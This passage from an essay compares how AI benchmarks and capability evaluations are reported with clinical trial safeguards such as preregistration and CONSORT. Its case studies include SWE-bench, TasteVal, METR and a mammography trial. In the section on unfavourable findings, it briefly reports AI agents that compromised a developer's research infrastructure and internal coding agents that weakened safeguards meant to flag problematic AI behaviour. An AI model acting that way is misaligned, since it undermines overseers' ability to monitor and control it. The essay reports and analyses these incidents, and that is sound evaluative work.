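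The likely size of the gain is also uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation in two ways that are hard to reconcile: the gain is about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In a real test, which is more informative, the researchers submitted two different versions of one model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them.

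Chance alone could produce a smaller gain. When the researchers tested identical copies of a model, each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If 27 identical versions were tested with the same margin of error, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so at least part of the winner's lead would have been real.

Developers also have innocent reasons for testing privately. A developer usually ends up with several candidate versions, each better at different things, and has to choose one. The choice misleads readers only if the developer publishes the same score it used to choose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes partly from Cohere, a competitor of Meta and Google, though the researchers disclose this and describe their own private submissions.

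Private testing can also make the model itself better suited to the test, which has no real parallel in medicine. Each private version on Chatbot Arena collects more of the questions users ask, and a developer can train on those. In an experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A high score may therefore be repeatable and hold up after every statistical correction, yet still be a poor guide to the model's performance elsewhere.

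### When a developer changes the test

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test it had released in August 2024. The test consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese edition of the post, reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company therefore examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%, close to the leading model's 80.9%.

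OpenAI's second reason was that models had been able to learn from the problems and their solutions during training. This raises scores while faulty tests lower them, so a score affected by both is hard to interpret. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI's change of measure seems justified. The company dated it, gave its reasons and published figures that others could check. If it had only wanted a better number, it could have removed the 82 faulty problems and reported a higher percentage on the rest. Still, a change of measure after years of visible results would look suspicious in a trial, and a developer may be tempted to abandon a test on which its rivals are doing well. The audit was also one-sided. OpenAI examined only the problems that models failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but not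 tests that accepted wrong solutions.

A change that makes a test harder can also favour a new model. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI reported results on "Production Benchmarks", a set of difficult conversations it introduced because its earlier safety tests had become too easy. OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models had not yet responded well, and warned that the error rates did not represent average use.

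That selection biases comparisons between new models and old ones. Suppose two equally good models each fail one conversation in ten, at random. A tester collects 100 conversations that the older model failed and gives them to the newer one, which passes about 90 of them. The newer model would appear far safer without being any better. The actual distortion would be smaller, because a conversation that is hard for one model is usually hard for the next. But some of a new model's apparent progress on such a set could come from how the developer chose the cases.

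METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete. Its January 2026 update is a good example of a declared amendment (METR, 2026). METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and accounted for every change: it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 a new estimate of the human time, and 13 both. A reader who suspects that the changes favoured some model can therefore see how many tasks to ask about. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

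### TasteVal's eight tasks

OpenAI based its claim about its research intern on internal data. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a related ability at P-Zero Research, a company outside the big laboratories. They measured how well models design AI research experiments and draw conclusions from them. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every test, to limit the effect of programming skill on the results.

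The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and had at least two of them attempt each task. They then tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. Both experts and models had 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training and running AI models.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the amount of computing the experts need to reach a given score divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same score. If the experts needed 20 hours on the chip and the model needed 10, the multiplier would be 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

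The comparison favored the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline but averaged each model's six attempts. Opus 5.5 still outperformed them. It refused one of the tasks, but its multiplier was almost the same, at 2.25, when everyone was compared on the other seven.

The small number of tasks is a more serious limit. Each model made up to 48 attempts, but results often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn accounted for this when they calculated the interval, which is why it is so wide. At its lower end, 1.15, performance is only slightly better than the experts'.

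The performance multiplier, a second measure of progress, compares the quality of the final results regardless of how much computing each side used. It doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, whereas the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The choice between them greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improvements in this kind of research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. Someone using the performance multiplier would have had no acceleration to put into the model.

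They had a reason to favour the compute multiplier, since forecasters need to know how much further a given amount of computing will go. They also gave both measures in the abstract, so they did not hide the slower one. But only a plan dated before the tests could show that they chose the main measure without knowing which would give the more striking result.

They found the turning point of December 2025 by searching the data for the date that best divided the trend in two. Such a search can produce a turning point by chance, so they repeated it in every simulated sample when calculating the interval for the recent doubling time. That interval runs from 1.7 to five months. The other measure showed no clear acceleration, but with only eight tasks, the test for a change of pace (p = 0.12) could easily have missed a real change.

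Jaffe and Sherburn are careful about how far the result applies, since their tasks provide a quick, reliable score after each experiment and real research seldom does. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts never attempted this harder version. Still, it is a reason not to treat the 2.3 as a measure of general research ability. They also list the likely biases in each direction. One may understate the models' performance, because an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

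### When a low score is the welcome result

Developers have reason to want both high and low scores on tasks like those in TasteVal. A high score helps sell a model as a research assistant. But AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, also treat automated AI research as a capability to watch, so a low score helps a company argue that its model is safe to release.

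Medicine has something similar in the reporting of side effects. A drug company wants to find few of them, and the easiest way to find few is to ask few patients, stop early and never enquire about the embarrassing ones. For a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, the usual warnings about flexible testing can therefore point the wrong way:

| What the tester does | Effect on "the model can do this well" | Effect on "the model cannot do this" |
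|---|---|---|
| Tries many prompts and reports the best score | Exaggerates ordinary performance | Strengthens the claim if the score stays low |
| Uses few tasks or participants | Luck may look like skill | A real ability may go undetected |
| Compares the model with the best of several experts | Makes the claim harder to support | Makes it easier to report a score "below expert level" |
| Counts refusals as failures | Makes the model look less able | Hides what it could do if someone got past its safeguards |

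Weak elicitation is the simplest way to get a low score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort, and its multiplier rose with the amount of reasoning. They also tested a version that had to keep thinking while it waited for each experiment to finish. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. The extra reasoning raised the total cost by 53%, which a developer hoping for a low score has little reason to pay.

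Safeguards can have the same effect. Jaffe and Sherburn treated refusals as missing data. Scoring them as failures would have made Opus 5.5 look less capable, although refusing a task does not show that a model is unable to do it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some developers publish results only for models with safeguards applied, which makes the models appear less dangerous than they would be if a user got around the safeguards. They also warn that readers may be unable to tell from a report whether a low score came from the model's limits, weak elicitation or a failure to test the safeguards hard enough.

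Making a test harder also lowers scores. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, an existing test about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. It said this made the test "harder and more realistic", which is probably true, because people working in a laboratory don't get a list of four possible answers. A stricter endpoint makes it harder for a company to show that its drug works, whereas a stricter test of whether a model knows too much about biology makes a reassuring result more likely. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test and ask developers to document them clearly.

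Small samples are especially misleading in uplift studies. Suppose people working alone complete a hazardous task 30% of the time, and people with an AI model complete it 60% of the time. A study with ten people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time. With 100 people in each group, it would almost always find one. A developer that treated "no significant uplift" as reassuring would therefore have an incentive to run the smaller study, even though the model had doubled people's success rate.

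Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of this kind, which measured how much the model helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues think such trials can be very informative, but less so if outsiders cannot examine the method. To judge a safety claim, readers most need to know the largest uplift that the result has not ruled out. That figure depends on the number of participants and the spread of their scores.

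In TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78. A company could not use this result to advertise that the model matched the best experts or to reassure a regulator that it fell short of them.

The argument for reversed incentives is a strong reason to ask developers how hard they tried to elicit a model's abilities, but it is not evidence that any developer has tested badly on purpose. Weak elicitation also takes the least effort and is the default under time pressure, and McCaslin and colleagues note that teams often conduct these tests on tight commercial schedules. Developers still have an incentive to boast. OpenAI announced its research intern with some pride, although the same ability counts as a risk.

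### What the audits measured

Three recent projects have looked at AI reporting more broadly, but they measured different things, and one did not study developers.

McCaslin and colleagues developed their STREAM standard, which also serves as a scoring guide, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its criteria include whether a report states which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. The scores measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by completely describing a poor test.

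Reuel and colleagues measured existing practice by collecting results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Repeating a test reliably requires settings such as the wording of the prompt and the limit on the length of the answer. For results that both a developer and an outside tester had published, the researchers compared the share of these settings that each had supplied. The outside testers had supplied 16.6% and the developers 0.0%.

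The developers' zero may understate what they reported. Reuel and colleagues took the results from a shared database, so a setting that a developer had mentioned in a footnote could count as missing if no one had copied it into the database. The outside testers' 16.6% is also low.

They also found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party, so readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. This shows that scores depend heavily on who runs the test, but the figure covers differences in both directions, so it doesn't show that developers' scores are too high.

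In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that had tested language models in areas such as medicine, law and education. They registered their analysis plan and searched for studies from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 qualified. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

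The typical paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap was growing by about four points a year. But few papers stated when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the dates. For the 746 papers that stated one and tested a model on the index, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the lag, or researchers who record their dates also tend to use newer models.

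Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" as a whole instead of the models tested. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether it was on. A reader could easily conclude that AI cannot do something that the best models can do, although Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with a newer model to see whether the result would change.

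This bias is the opposite of the one people usually suspect in developers, and its causes are more mundane. Newer models cost more, and journals are slow to publish. Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not accuse researchers of bad faith. Their audit shows that weak elicitation and sweeping conclusions can occur together without a commercial motive, so a developer's low score on a dangerous capability does not prove that it had one.

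None of these projects compared a developer's published results with an earlier plan, which is how Chan and colleagues detected switched endpoints in Danish trials. The projects support the claim that outsiders often cannot check AI results, but they don't estimate how often developers change a success criterion to suit themselves.

### Unfavourable findings

AI developers' reports contain a fair amount of bad news, so developers don't publish only what helps them. OpenAI's September announcement about its research intern also disclosed that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. After the discovery on 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

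The same post reported early evidence that Astra, an OpenAI model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. Reporting this is the opposite of what the reversed incentive would lead us to expect, and the finding was inconvenient for OpenAI. The company restricted the model to more secure systems, and the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. OpenAI also published the less flattering fact that use of other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline.

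Its later reports were similar. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. The November figures included success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users.

Such disclosures suggest that developers don't hide everything unwelcome, but they do not rule out selective reporting. Trial teams that switched endpoints also published some negative results. To judge how selective a company was, a reader would need to know which findings it withheld, and no register lists them. Some bad news would also have been difficult to keep quiet. OpenAI's pause, for example, followed an incident involving another company, Hugging Face. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also makes the model look capable.

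A study that a company could easily have withheld is better evidence of candour. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Where more than one choice was reasonable, Anthropic had randomly assigned the agent to favour one of them, and the analysts went with that choice 86% of the time.

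The assignment was random, so the analysts cannot have agreed with the agent so often merely because it had picked the better option. The sample is modest, but the result is large enough that this matters little. If each analyst made one such choice, the 95% interval would run from 74% to 93%. The finding is awkward for a company whose customers expect to keep control of important decisions.

Some AI evaluators also rely on AI to assess results. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its agents' success, and Jaffe and Sherburn used an agent based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating, although they confirmed by hand the cases it flagged. If evaluators defer to their agents as readily as Anthropic's analysts did, a model may influence which analysis they choose, even when they have no particular result in mind.

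## AI studies that fixed their success criteria in advance

In three recent studies of AI, the researchers decided beforehand how they would judge the result. The team running a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening registered a numerical threshold. METR fixed the tasks and the measure for its experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers, but set no threshold. SPECFORM's author, who studied how language models turn written theories into programs, sealed 27 criteria before the experiment could begin.

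### The Swedish mammography trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which takes a lot of their time. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of the work. Software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the riskiest tenth or so, with suspicious areas marked for them. In the control group, two radiologists read everything without AI.

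The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists two success criteria. The team would call the trial successful if the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. This allowance, called a non-inferiority margin, makes sense for a method whose main attraction is saving work. The team would call AI superior only if the rate was lower by a statistically and clinically significant amount.

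The team also planned an early safety check once 80,000 women had enrolled, which required AI-supported screening to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. medwireNews reported that AI-supported screening found cancers at a similar rate to double reading, with less work, and that the team considered it safe. The team stressed that the primary endpoint needed two years of follow-up. The Swedish team published its early results and continued its trial, whereas Nipro had cited good early results as a reason to end the Stemirac trial.

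Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the full results for 105,934 randomly assigned women, less 19 exclusions:

| Measurement | With AI | Without AI | Role in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Primary endpoint |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Secondary |
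| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | Secondary |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 | Secondary, descriptive |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 | Secondary, descriptive |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types ("non-luminal A") | 43 | 59 | Secondary, descriptive |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its criterion for non-inferiority. The confidence interval also includes 1, and the p-value for a difference was 0.41, so the trial did not meet the criterion for superiority. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in the interval cancer rate to an 18% rise.

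The trial passed narrowly. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, so even a trial of 106,000 women is fairly small for an event this rare. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval determines the result, as it usually does, two or three more cancers in the AI group would have taken the trial past its margin. Even equal numbers in the two groups would have meant failure, because the confidence interval would have reached about 1.34.

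The difference in sensitivity is easier to distinguish from chance (p = 0.031), although the p-value would exceed the threshold after correcting for even two secondary endpoints. The difference also means less for patients than it might seem to. By the usual definition of sensitivity, the percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. A count of detected cancers includes both kinds, which is a good reason to prefer interval cancers as the primary endpoint.

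Gommers and colleagues called the interval cancer rate "non-inferior" and presented the counts of cancer types as descriptive. Their conclusion is slightly more positive, listing the "fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics" among the trial's favourable outcomes and suggesting that health services may consider adopting the method.

Other accounts went further. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, put "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in the headline of its *MASAI RCT* (2026) and added a 27% fall in aggressive cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) said AI-assisted screening had "achieved" the 12% reduction, and a headline in The ASCO Post described AI as lowering the rate. The *Lancet*'s press release was titled "AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers",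 according to the reference list in AJMC (2026).

The percentages correctly describe the women in the trial, but it is a mistake to credit AI with the differences. Even for the largest, 43 aggressive cancers against 59, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big more than 10% of the time.

The paper reported its primary endpoint and drew the right conclusion about it, so none of this is outcome switching. Registration did not prevent the exaggeration, but it makes it easy to detect, because the public registry entry reserves the word "superior" for a result that the trial did not get.

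The registry copy shows only the current wording, so readers would have to check the registry's dated versions to find out when the team wrote down the 20% margin. Gommers and colleagues do, however, describe the analysis as defined in the protocol. The registry entry also gives the age range as 40 to 74, while medwireNews gives 40 to 80. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, including a few older women should not have favoured either group.

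### METR's experiment with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

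METR's endpoint was the time to finish a task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without more work getting done. METR had the programmers define their tasks before random assignment, so they could not later split one job into three.

METR also collected forecasts. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts, whom METR paid according to their accuracy, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). After the study, the programmers still believed AI had made them 20% faster. Forecasts record what people expected but do not define success. With these forecasts on record, nobody could plausibly claim afterwards that the slowdown had been obvious.

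The trial was less tightly planned than the Swedish one. Becker and colleagues cite no registered analysis plan. The closest substitute is the briefing they gave the expert forecasters partway through, before they knew the result. There they defined the speedup as a simple ratio of average times, by which AI made tasks take 34% longer. The 19% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for difficulty, because the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts.

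The adjustment is sensible, the paper gives both figures, and the direction of the result is the same with or without the adjustment. Adjusting made the result less dramatic, which researchers seeking attention would not want, but it also moved the result closer to what METR's staff would have expected, since many of them thought highly of current AI systems. A dated plan would have shown whether the researchers had always meant to adjust.

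Becker and colleagues also disclosed smaller departures from their plan. They randomized the first 25 tasks with a more elaborate method, then dropped it because the programmers' task lists were too short for it. Without those tasks, the slowdown is 20%. They also excluded three programmers, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread use of AI on tasks where it was not allowed.

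The paper then examines 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, but warns that the data are too limited for firm conclusions about subgroups. For example, the only programmer who reported more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which would fit the idea that the tool takes practice. After publication, a second programmer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. With both in the subgroup, the speedup fell to roughly zero.

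METR also chose its headline result after seeing the data. METR (2025) explained that the evidence was stronger for the gap between developers' beliefs and reality than for the slowdown, whose confidence interval came close to zero. It considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup" but led with the slowdown, partly because that result seemed to conflict with METR's earlier work on what AI agents can do. The choice looks honest, but METR would not have had to make it if it had named a primary endpoint in advance.

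### A declared change of design

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and in February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) attributed this mainly to more and more programmers refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The table shows the results of both experiments and of a later pilot with a different design.

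| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | AI allowed or not, task by task | 19% more time with AI (2% to 39% more) |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | The same | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | The same | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | A newer model or an older one, on one fixed task | The newer model's users needed 4.4 hours to match 8 hours' work with the older one |

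The study had problems besides refusals. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

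METR changed its design after seeing the data, and claimed that the real effect was bigger and closer to what many people expected. A drug company could make a similar argument after a disappointing trial, saying that the drug must be better than it looks because the patients who would have benefited most did not enrol.

METR's case is stronger than the drug company's would be. It published the estimates it distrusted, released the data, and admitted that its decision to cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour had probably made the selection worse. Before the second experiment started, the 2025 paper had already listed reluctance to give up AI as a possible source of bias and mentioned a programmer who was unlikely to take part again for that reason.

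*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the released data, offers some support. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If people held back tasks of that kind, the overall figure would be too low. But 12% is still modest, and nobody knows how AI would have performed on the missing tasks.

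METR does not mention setting a rule before the experiment for how many refusals would make the design unusable. Such a rule would have shown that the decision did not depend on the results. The announcement is still a good amendment in most respects, because it is dated, gives detailed reasons and includes the old results.

People misused the numbers despite the careful wording. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) reports seeing posts that presented the 18% as a new finding that AI boosts productivity. That figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

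METR has since tried two of the six alternatives it listed in February. In one, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Such answers need caution, because the programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by 39 percentage points.

The other was the pilot in the last row of the table, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Nobody had to work without AI, so there was less reason to refuse, and nobody could hold back tasks because everyone had the same one.

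The drawback is that the pilot measures how much better one model is than another for this kind of work, and no longer measures how either compares with no AI, which was the original question. It also has a single task, so the result may not hold for others. A chart that ran from "19% slower" in 2025 to "1.8 times faster" in 2026 would connect two different measurements.

### SPECFORM's 108 checks

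A psychological theory written in words leaves many decisions to whoever turns it into a program. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, asked whether the layout of the text could narrow those decisions. He compared a theory written as connected prose with the same statements written as instructions that specified what to hold fixed, what to change, and which way the result should move. If the instructions were clearer, two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, should write programs that behave more alike. The design called for 320 requests in 16 blocks.

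Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with independent time-stamps. The study then assigned the two layouts using random numbers that a US government service generated after the plan was sealed, so Panossian could not have fitted the plan to the assignment or picked an assignment to suit the plan. The paper is dated 9 August.

The study tested two hypotheses, one about how the programs respond when a single input changes and one about how two inputs interact. Each had to meet 27 criteria under two methods of analysis, for a total of 108 checks. The first hypothesis passed 7 of its 54 checks and the second passed 12, for a total of 19. The plan required every check to pass, so the registered verdict was "not supported".

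One of the two primary endpoints tested whether a program resembled its counterpart from the same theory more than it resembled programs from other theories. The plan required a score of 0.80, but the scores ranged from 0.469 to 0.523, which is what chance would give. The other endpoint directly measured how far apart the two models' programs were. For the second hypothesis, the instructions brought the programs closer together. Under one method of analysis, this result remained statistically significant after a correction for 20 tests. Under the other, the effect was about a tenth as large and below the minimum that Panossian had registered.

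A rule this strict makes a false success very unlikely, but it can also reject a real effect. If the instructions worked and each of the 108 checks independently had a 99% chance of passing, all of them would pass only 34% of the time. The real checks overlap, which would raise that figure, but a study with a sound theory could still easily fail one or two. A verdict of "not supported" therefore carries little information on its own.

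SPECFORM missed 89 checks, including a primary endpoint that stayed at chance level throughout, so it would also have failed under a much more lenient rule. All the checks draw on the same 16 randomised blocks, so the misses are not independent pieces of evidence. Sixteen blocks may also be too few to detect a small effect, so the study is evidence against the large, consistent effect that Panossian predicted but does not rule out a smaller one.

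The rule was most useful for the one result that showed a change. "Explicit instructions make models' programs more alike" could have been the title of an ordinary paper, with a p-value to support it. Panossian reported it as one result among many, next to an analysis that gave a different estimate of its size. But the plan had not specified which analysis to trust if they differed, so it gives no guidance on how seriously to take the finding. A plan with fewer criteria, ranked by importance, and a stated way to interpret mixed results would probably have been more informative.

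The departures from the plan were minor, and Panossian disclosed them. Panossian had to repeat three runs for the second hypothesis after a check of stored time-stamp files timed out. This broke a rule that each run happen only once, and the software labelled that part of the study "INVALID", although all the data were intact. Panossian left the sealed plan unedited, including three statements that were no longer true. An earlier version of the apparatus had also failed, before anyone had seen its results.

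Unlike a public registry entry, a sealed plan can stay hidden. The time-stamp proves when the author wrote the plan, but someone could seal five plans and reveal only the one that worked. There is no sign of that here, and someone doing this would be unlikely to reveal a plan that led to a null result.

### Who chooses to register

Of these three studies, one met its criterion, one contradicted nearly everyone's forecasts and one failed by a wide margin. These results are less flattering than those developers usually announce, but three studies are too few to show how often fixing criteria in advance would change the results of AI research. METR's trial is also well known partly because its result was surprising, and similar studies with less surprising results may have gone unnoticed.

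The researchers also chose to fix their success criteria in advance so, as with psychology's Registered Reports, they might have reported much the same results without a plan. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that AI still has no common standards for randomised studies, which leaves researchers in the field especially free to choose.

None of the three studies was a developer's test of its own model before release. METR is a non-profit, and SPECFORM is academic work with no product depending on the result. The Swedish trial comes closest, since a company sells the software, but public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the research. The trial also took almost five years from first enrolment to full results, while an AI developer may release several models in a single year.

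## Which clinical trial safeguards would work for AI evaluations

Two checklists, both updated in 2025 by the same group of researchers, set out what medicine now expects of a randomised trial. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items for the protocol, which is the plan a team writes before the trial. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for the report the team publishes afterwards. Both lists concern disclosure, so a team can meet every item and still run a poor trial, but readers will be able to see that it was poor.

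AI testing has no checklist in general use. Two proposals from 2026 come closest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for uplift studies and similar experiments on people, and Vaccaro's template covers experiments whose subjects are AI agents. Neither was written for the tests that developers run before releasing a model, so the safeguards below borrow from both.

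### Dated plans and declared changes

A time-stamped plan stops a team from choosing its endpoint after seeing the results, as long as it is specific. SPIRIT calls for four details about each endpoint: what the team measures, how it expresses each participant's result (as a change from the start, for example), how it summarises a group's results, and when it measures. A plan for evaluating an AI agent needs more details. Vaccaro's template calls for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on output and retries, and a rule for questions the model refuses to answer. If another model does the scoring, researchers also register its version and instructions.

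The registration date is weaker evidence in AI testing than in medicine. If a team registers a trial before the first patient enrols, it cannot have results yet, and hospital records show when patients enrolled. But an AI developer could run an evaluation in an afternoon, register the version that worked and run it again the next day. The template therefore requires researchers to declare that they have not started collecting data. They must also describe their pilot runs, including which models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about this. It would be safer for an outside body to hold the test tasks and release them only after the developer has registered its plan.

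Plans sometimes have to change, and an amendment log helps readers judge whether a change was innocent. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of a trial whose primary endpoint was death from any cause. Fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would have been too small to detect a difference. The steering committee added a second primary endpoint that counted hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease as well as deaths. The monitoring board had found the problem in a masked analysis, so the low death rate did not reveal which treatment was doing better.

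Teams often leave such changes out of their reports. The same CONSORT document cites two studies, including the Danish audit, that compared the protocols of 150 trials in total with their publications. Many of the teams had changed a primary endpoint, and none of their reports mentioned the change.

AI testers can record changes easily because version-control software dates every edit. Establishing who had already seen the scores is harder. In a blinded trial, the team formally learns the results at a set point, so readers can tell which changes came before it. In an AI company, scores may appear on a shared screen while the test is still running. An amendment log for an evaluation therefore needs to list who had access to which scores on the date of each change. If a metric has to change partway through a study, the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend reporting the results under both the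 old and new versions.

### Sample size, stopping and scoring

SPIRIT calls for teams to explain how they chose the sample size, when they will look at interim results, who will see them and who can end the trial. This guards against the false successes that repeated looks produce. (The CONSORT document puts the risk at about 19% for five uncorrected looks, but in Pocock's table that is the figure for ten.)

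In most AI tests, the developer can set the number of tasks in advance and run them all regardless of early results. Clinical trials need a more complicated rule because a medical team may have to stop early if it would be wrong to keep giving patients the worse treatment. A model can usually complete all its planned tasks without harming anyone.

Uplift studies are closer to clinical trials because they need human participants. The *Principles and Guidelines* advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, with a significance threshold of 0.005. By the usual formula, a study needs roughly 170 to 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. Anthropic's trial with professional analysts had 50 people in total.

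Elicitation has no natural sample size, because a team looking for a dangerous ability can always try one more prompt. Fixing the number of tasks doesn't determine when the team should stop. The team could instead register a minimum effort, such as 200 hours of expert work, and a commitment to continue while scores are still rising.

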